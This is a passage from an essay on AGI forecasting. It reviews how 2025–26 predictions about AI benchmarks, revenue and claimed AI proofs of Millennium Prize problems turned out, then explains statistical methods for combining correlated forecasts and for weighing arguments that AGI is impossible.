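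| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both. He hadn't expected a FrontierMath score of at least 90% until 2030.

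He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also mistakenly expected similar progress to add a similar number of percentage points to a score, whatever its starting level. If a score doubled from 2% to 4% in one year, he expected the same progress in a later year to raise it from 10% to about 12%, when it might raise it to 20%.

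Todd has an interest in this conclusion, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he also reports unfavorable results. Three of his panel forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

Some forecasts have been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results for 2025 with the median forecasts in an earlier survey. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the best score was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Forecasters can evidently predict a score a year ahead at least some of the time. In August 2025, Todd gave a lower figure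 for a date a year later.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest known error was in a prediction about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as their example of a problem for which nobody can predict a solution date, because solving it depends on an insight no one has had yet.

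On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to another of them. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smoothly moving fluid can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours. OpenAI says their proof shows that a fluid starting at rest can break down if a smooth force pushes it.

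Nobody has formally validated the proof yet, and Todd thinks validation could take several years. OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement correctly expresses the problem. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen still believes the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

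Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described the result as massive but controversial. Part of the controversy is about credit. Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of AI, and Buckmaster says OpenAI started only after hearing about their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public.

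More claims followed:

- **Yang–Mills theory.** In October OpenAI said it had proved the first half of this problem from particle physics. A committee of five physicists, chosen by OpenAI, accepted the proof on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten's guess that the second half is still "pretty far off".
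- **The Riemann hypothesis.** Alpöge's proof, which he produced with Claude in November, also exists as Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists had certified it. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* was more cautious, saying that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the code states the real problem. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct.
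- **Navier–Stokes without a force.** Alpöge and Buckmaster also claim that a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't released by late November.

The 2054 forecast could still be right only if all the claimed full solutions were wrong, or if the human contribution disqualified the correct ones. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis himself, so OpenAI's proof is the clearest case of an AI solving such a problem.

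Few people predicted this. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Noam Brown of OpenAI, where researchers had just set the model to work on all six remaining problems, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict such progress in July 2025, in a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### Predictions that came too early

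The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes unusually fast progress, so it is a useful test of the most aggressive forecasts. The group estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and a later update put the figure at 70% to 90%. At that updated pace, an event the scenario places 30 months after publication would happen after 33 to 43 months. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

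*AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate forecasts so far, predicting only slightly faster progress than has occurred. But the most dramatic events it predicts are still in the future, and its accuracy on revenue and test scores doesn't guarantee that they will happen.

Some company leaders' predictions have not come true by the dates they gave. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) notes that Elon Musk, asked in May 2024 how long AGI would take, replied, "Next year." Musk later gave his company's next model, Grok 5, a 10% chance of being AGI. The scorecard also gives a low mark to the prediction that AI agents would "materially change the output of companies" in 2025, because most firms were still struggling to get beyond trials. Similarly, between about 2017 and 2022, companies repeatedly promised driverless cars within a few years, and some of those companies have since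 given up.

Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic growth by now. In March 2025 Todd expected most of the economy to carry on "pretty much as normal for a while", and it has. This was easier to predict than a test score, because large economies rarely change much in 18 months. Still, forecasters who greatly underestimated what AI could do were roughly right about its economic effects. They either expected those effects to take time or assumed that AI would be weaker than it was, in which case they were right partly by luck.

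### Claims that machines never will

In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) complained that most people believed computers would never really think. Some critics made more specific claims. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition and that no computer can have it. Computers now translate between dozens of languages. Taube also seemed to argue that machines can't learn, though he admitted that a program had already learned to play draughts.

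Hubert Dreyfus's criticism has held up better. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 report expecting it to be weak, but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the AI of the time, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. His report was an excellent criticism of those methods, but some of it was wrong if taken literally, as the success of neural networks has since shown.

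It is easy to collect failed claims that machines will never do something, because such claims can't be proved right by waiting. A claim that no machine will ever write a great novel, for example, could be disproved any day but would still be unconfirmed after a century. A list of the claims that have been settled will therefore contain only failures. It would be fairer to give the sceptics a deadline too. If Taube or Dreyfus had said "not within twenty years", they would have been far more accurate than Simon and Good.

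Armstrong and Sotala suggest replacing a claim of impossibility with a weaker, testable one. They derive a prediction from John Lucas's argument about Gödel's theorem that advanced AI will have trouble reasoning about itself and that programmers will have to deal with this. That prediction might be true even though Lucas's conclusion doesn't follow from his argument.

### Why almost nobody can grade a forecast of AGI

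Every AGI date that has passed was too early, unless we accept the minority view that AGI already exists. This doesn't show that people generally expect AGI too soon, because only forecasts for early dates, such as 1980, have had time to fail. We can't know that a forecast for 2098 is too late until AGI arrives. Alexander's 2023 grading had the opposite bias, because its milestones could only arrive earlier than predicted.

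Probabilities are even harder to check. Samotsvety's forecasters gave AGI a 10% chance by 2026, and if the year ends without it, they may still have been right. If they had given 10% to each of a hundred unrelated events, we could check whether about ten happened. But AGI will arrive once at most, so we can't test a single forecaster's probability for it this way.

We can therefore judge AGI forecasters only by their record on other things, such as test scores, revenue and milestones. How much that record counts depends on how closely those things are connected to AGI. Todd expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as FrontierMath requires, and discovering something new, but the proofs of 2026 suggest that the gap was narrower than he thought. There is still a wide gap between high test scores and a visibly different economy. Someone who underestimated the scores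 may also have underestimated what else AI needs to replace a worker. The first mistake would make their AGI forecast too late, and the second would make it too early.

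## How should the dates and the arguments for "never" be weighed together?

Nobody can yet grade a forecast of AGI, but a reader can check what it assumes, correct for that, and combine it with the chance that AGI never comes. The same steps work for any published date:

1. Choose one definition of AGI. If a forecast uses another, decide whether that makes its date too early or too late for yours.
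2. Find the condition the forecast depends on and put back whatever it leaves out.
3. Ask how the forecasters came to be included and what they gain from an early or a late date.
4. Check how their other predictions about AI turned out.
5. Average the probabilities of a few forecasters who formed their views separately, then allow for the chance that AGI is impossible.
6. Keep the whole range of dates as well as the median.

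Even the first step takes care, because one source may describe AGI in two ways. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional. A footnote to the same post sets a much higher bar, defining the milestone as the first year a system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Comparing the panel's date with another forecast therefore requires first knowing which wording the panelists answered.

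### Putting back what a forecast leaves out

| Condition | Who uses it | What the date leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Science continues without major disruption | AI Impacts, for HLMI | Wars and collapses in research funding |
| AGI arrives before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute | Every future in which AGI comes later or never |
| Development goes as fast as technically feasible | AI Futures Project | Bans, pauses and other deliberate slowdowns |

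Each of these forecasts would give a later date without its condition. The institute's condition is the easiest to remove because its panelists also estimated how likely it was to hold. Their answers imply an 80% chance that it holds and, if it does, a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, or about 40% overall. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The conditional chance is 75% by 2065, so if it rises evenly from 2050, the overall median falls in about 2057 or 2058.

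Multiplying two group medians is only approximate, as three imaginary panelists show:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Chloe | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **27%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own chances is 27%. It is safer to multiply each panelist's answers before taking the median, which requires the individual replies.

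### What forecasters and sceptics gain

Leaders of AI companies have the clearest reason to give early dates, since the prospect of AGI in a few years attracts investors and staff. People who think AGI is far away are also less likely to run one of these companies. 80,000 Hours still wouldn't dismiss these leaders entirely, because they see the next generation of systems before anyone else.

Todd found their past predictions only slightly too optimistic, which also counts in their favour. His rule for their six-month predictions suggests multiplying the forecast time by up to three. Applying this to Hassabis's October forecast of two to three years gives two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. This correction is crude, because errors about the next six months may be a poor guide to errors over longer periods.

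Published AI researchers have less money at stake, and surveys reach many who don't work on AGI. But people who think the field is hopeless rarely publish in it, so even a broad survey leaves out some doubters. Metaculus has a stronger selection effect, because its users choose which questions to answer, and those who answer the AGI question are probably unusually interested in AI.

The superforecasters of 2022 had the opposite weakness, since they had earned that title by predicting political events and knew less about AI. 80,000 Hours notes that their predictions about growth in training compute have already proved wrong. It also doubts whether skill at predicting next year's events carries over to radical changes decades away.

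Sceptics have something to gain too. A critic of the hype wins readers and speaking invitations. A researcher with a rival method may get more funding if people come to see language models as a dead end. Anyone who has put "never" in a book title would be embarrassed to change their mind. AI safety organisations, by contrast, benefit from early dates, which make their work seem more urgent.

These motives are a reason to discount a date given without supporting reasons, because the reader has to take it on trust. They matter much less for an argument whose steps anyone can check. Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI sells books, and AI companies would like it to be wrong, but neither fact affects how strong the case is.

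### Why many forecasts may count as few

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) describes a famous example of an accurate crowd. Nearly 800 people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox, and Francis Galton reported in 1907 that their median guess was only nine pounds out. Some guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled.

AGI forecasters' errors probably cancel out less than independent forecasters' would, because they study the same charts and read one another. Scott Alexander, for example, mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, so his date and the group's amount to little more than one forecast. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* found it hard to separate their own view from deference, because they had formed that view by talking to so many other people.

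Statisticians can estimate how much such overlap matters. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group whose errors are correlated is worth a smaller number of independent sources. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula:

equivalent number of independent forecasters = J ÷ [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

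Here J is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In the last row of the table, J is the number of researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey.

| Forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters give about as much information as two independent ones, and adding another 1,480 makes almost no difference. A large survey can very precisely measure what researchers believe without bringing us much closer to the true date.

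Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AGI. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In studies of economic forecasting the figure was 0.82 to 0.96. But these are correlations between opinions, which can be high just because everyone is responding correctly to the same facts. To measure the correlation between errors, we would need to know the right answer for AGI, and we don't know it.

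When people learn what others think, they usually move towards the more common answers. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that a group can then seem to agree on a value far from the truth. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* finds that rewards can make this worse.

But discussion isn't always harmful. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes conflicting results, including some experiments in which discussion improved both individual and group estimates. A forecaster who changes her date may have learned from a colleague that her reasoning was mistaken, or she may only want to avoid looking foolish, and outsiders often can't tell which.

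### Averaging or following the best forecaster

Adopting the date of the person with the best record is risky, because part of any top ranking is luck, which may not last. Mannes and colleagues illustrate this with a panel of about 50 economists. Sung Won Sohn made the most accurate forecasts of the second half of 2005, but for the first half of 2006 he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

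Many people distrust averages because they expect an average to be only as good as the typical forecaster. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five people who predict the audience for a series of films, with average errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how wrong the average of the five predictions would be, 67 of the 96 answered 30, the same as the typical forecaster's error.

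That is true only if all five err in the same direction. Suppose 100 people come to a film and the five predictions were 90, 120, 70, 140 and 50. Their average is 94, which is closer than any of the predictions. If the predictions were 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150, the average would be 130, and the best prediction would be much closer. Averaging therefore won't help much if nearly everyone expects AGI too early, or nearly everyone expects it too late.

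Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied American economic forecasts made since 1968 and found that averaging five to ten forecasters captured nearly all the benefit of averaging more. With larger groups, averaging reduced the typical squared error by about 40% for inflation but only 20% for growth, where the economists already tended to agree.

Mannes and colleagues recommend averaging the estimates of the three to six people with the best records. In their data, these groups consistently beat the top-ranked individual and did at least as well as the whole crowd. For AGI, we can judge forecasters only by their records on other questions, so it is hard to know who belongs in the group.

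Giving each forecaster a precise weight would be harder still. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains that estimating skill and correlation from a short record adds errors, so simpler methods often do better. A sensible choice is an equal average of a few different kinds of sources, such as a survey of researchers, a forecasting panel and a forecast based on trends, after adjusting them to the same definition of AGI.

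Forecasts should be combined by averaging their probabilities rather than their years. If one forecaster is nearly certain that AGI will arrive around 2030 and another is nearly certain it will arrive around 2070, the average year is 2050, which both think very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives about a 50% chance by 2035 and preserves the disagreement.

Even this method can be too cautious. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting theory and practice, notes that diversity among forecasters improves an average of numerical estimates but can make an average of probabilities worse. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Their combined evidence justifies odds of (7 ÷ 3) × (7 ÷ 3) to 1, or a probability of about 84%, but the average is still 70%.

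If both had found the same evidence, 70% would be right. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) makes the same point, showing that any number of identical experts are no more accurate than one and that many independent experts come close to certainty. AGI forecasters share so much evidence that a plain average of their forecasts is probably reasonable.

### Allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible

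Suppose the combined forecast is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, assuming that AGI is possible. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that it is impossible in principle should lower this to

P(AGI by 2040) = 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%

This correction applies only if the forecasters haven't already allowed for impossibility. AI Impacts' fitted curves always rise to 100% eventually, so they don't include that possibility. If a forecaster's curve levels off at 70%, the remaining 30% already covers "never", and multiplying by 0.7 would count the same doubt twice.

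Doubting present methods calls for a smaller correction. Suppose the 50% applies only if those methods work, and the reader sees a 30% chance that they won't. If they don't, and there is still a 10% chance that somebody finds another route by 2040, the total is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%. The reduction is smaller for later dates because researchers have more time to find another route.

The 30% itself should change as evidence comes in. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, asks how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Suppose the reader thinks that AI progress as fast as that of recent years had a probability of 0.2 if AGI is impossible and 0.6 if it is possible. Then

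P(impossible, given the progress) = (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.06 ÷ 0.48 = 12.5%

The result depends on how far apart the two probabilities are:

| Chance of this progress if AGI is impossible | If AGI is possible | New probability that AGI is impossible | Chance of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 3% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 12.5% | 44% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 22% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 26% | 37% |
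| 0.6 | 0.6 | 30% | 35% |

The row that applies depends on why the reader thinks AGI might be impossible. Mortimer Taube thought machines couldn't translate because they lack intuition, so good machine translation counts heavily against his view. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are useful partial models, so better models count less against their view. Machines' progress at writing software hardly affects Lucas's argument, because he never denied that a machine could do it.

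The 30% must also be the reader's view from before the progress happened, or someone who has already become less sceptical because of that progress will count it twice. Related evidence is easy to double-count too. Using 0.2 and 0.6 once for mathematics scores and again for programming scores would reduce the 30% to 4.5%, but the same improvements in AI models probably raised both sets of scores.

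### How far should an argument for "never" move the number?

A reader doesn't have to accept or reject an argument for "never" outright. Its conclusion follows only if every premise is true, so the argument alone can't justify more confidence than its weakest premise deserves. Suppose someone reads Landgrebe and Smith and gives these probabilities:

- 95% that the brain is a complex system in their sense
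- 30% that nobody will ever model such systems well enough
- 40% that AGI requires such a model

The argument can then support at most a 30% chance that AGI is impossible. If the three premises are independent, it supports only 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 11%.

Finding a flaw in an argument doesn't prove its conclusion false. If the same reader gives a 5% chance that AGI is impossible for some other reason, the total is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.05, or about 15%. But the reader shouldn't add up the arguments for "never" as if they were unrelated. Penrose's argument and Landgrebe and Smith's both depend on the brain doing something that no computer can match, so they are likely to fail together.

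The weakest premise in an argument for "never" is often an unstated one that links the argument to what machines can do. A reader might give Lucas a 20% chance of being right that people can see the truth of statements no machine can prove. Their forecast would still barely change, because a machine almost certainly doesn't need this ability to work as a lawyer or an engineer.

The argument from human perception has no such link either. Its conclusion is that people may never *agree* that a machine is intelligent, so it should lower only the chance of agreement:

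P(capable and agreed) = P(capable) × P(agreed, given capable)

If someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a capable machine will exist by 2100, and a 50% chance that people would recognise it if it did, they should put the chance of a recognised machine at 45%. Their doubt about recognition doesn't lower the 90% chance that the machine will exist.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 80% is the forecast chance that a panel will agree AGI has been achieved. If its experts thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the panel would refuse to recognise a capable machine, they would have to put the chance of such a machine existing at 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 89%. That figure would be lower if they also allowed for the chance that the panel might declare AGI too early.

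### Which year matters for a decision?

The median year is the right number for an even-money bet on whether AGI will arrive by a given date, but few decisions resemble that bet. Suppose a government needs four years and $1 billion to build a benefits system that could handle mass unemployment, and that facing mass unemployment without the system would cost $20 billion. If AGI has a 10% chance of causing mass unemployment just after those four years, the expected cost of not building the system is 10% × $20 billion = $2 billion, twice its price. This calculation is the same whether the median is 2045 or 2060.

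Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss it prevents, a ratio of 5% here. In an example from 80,000 Hours, 30% of experts say your plane will explode and 70% say it won't. You wouldn't treat their disagreement as a reason to board.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues against planning for any single period. By his reading, Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance that AI will first match the best human experts at nearly all mental work during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong period.

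Preparing too early can also do harm. A 30-year-old who expects AGI to make pensions pointless might stop saving $5,000 a year for five years. If she is wrong and her savings would have grown by 4% a year after inflation, she will have about $91,000 less at 65. Governments can make a similar mistake by writing detailed rules for today's systems that no longer fit when AGI arrives. Warnings can also lose credibility. Ord points out that people treat a named year as the moment they may start complaining that nothing has happened.

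He applies the same reasoning to his own work. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he thinks there is roughly a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time. Writing a book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. A quicker project is a better choice only if it is worth at least that much, yet people often abandon slow projects as if they had become worthless.

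A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* accepts Ord's wide range of dates but thinks most people should still concentrate on the early ones. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord agrees work on early AGI has advantages, because it tends to be more concrete, fewer people are doing it, and it prepares for the period when society is least ready. But Ord thinks governments pay too little attention to early AGI and some of his colleagues in AI safety pay too much.

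Ord compares the problem to living near a volcano when some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan immediately. But if it makes only that plan and the volcano doesn't erupt for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have spent building the earthworks. Different people can work on the plan and the earthworks.
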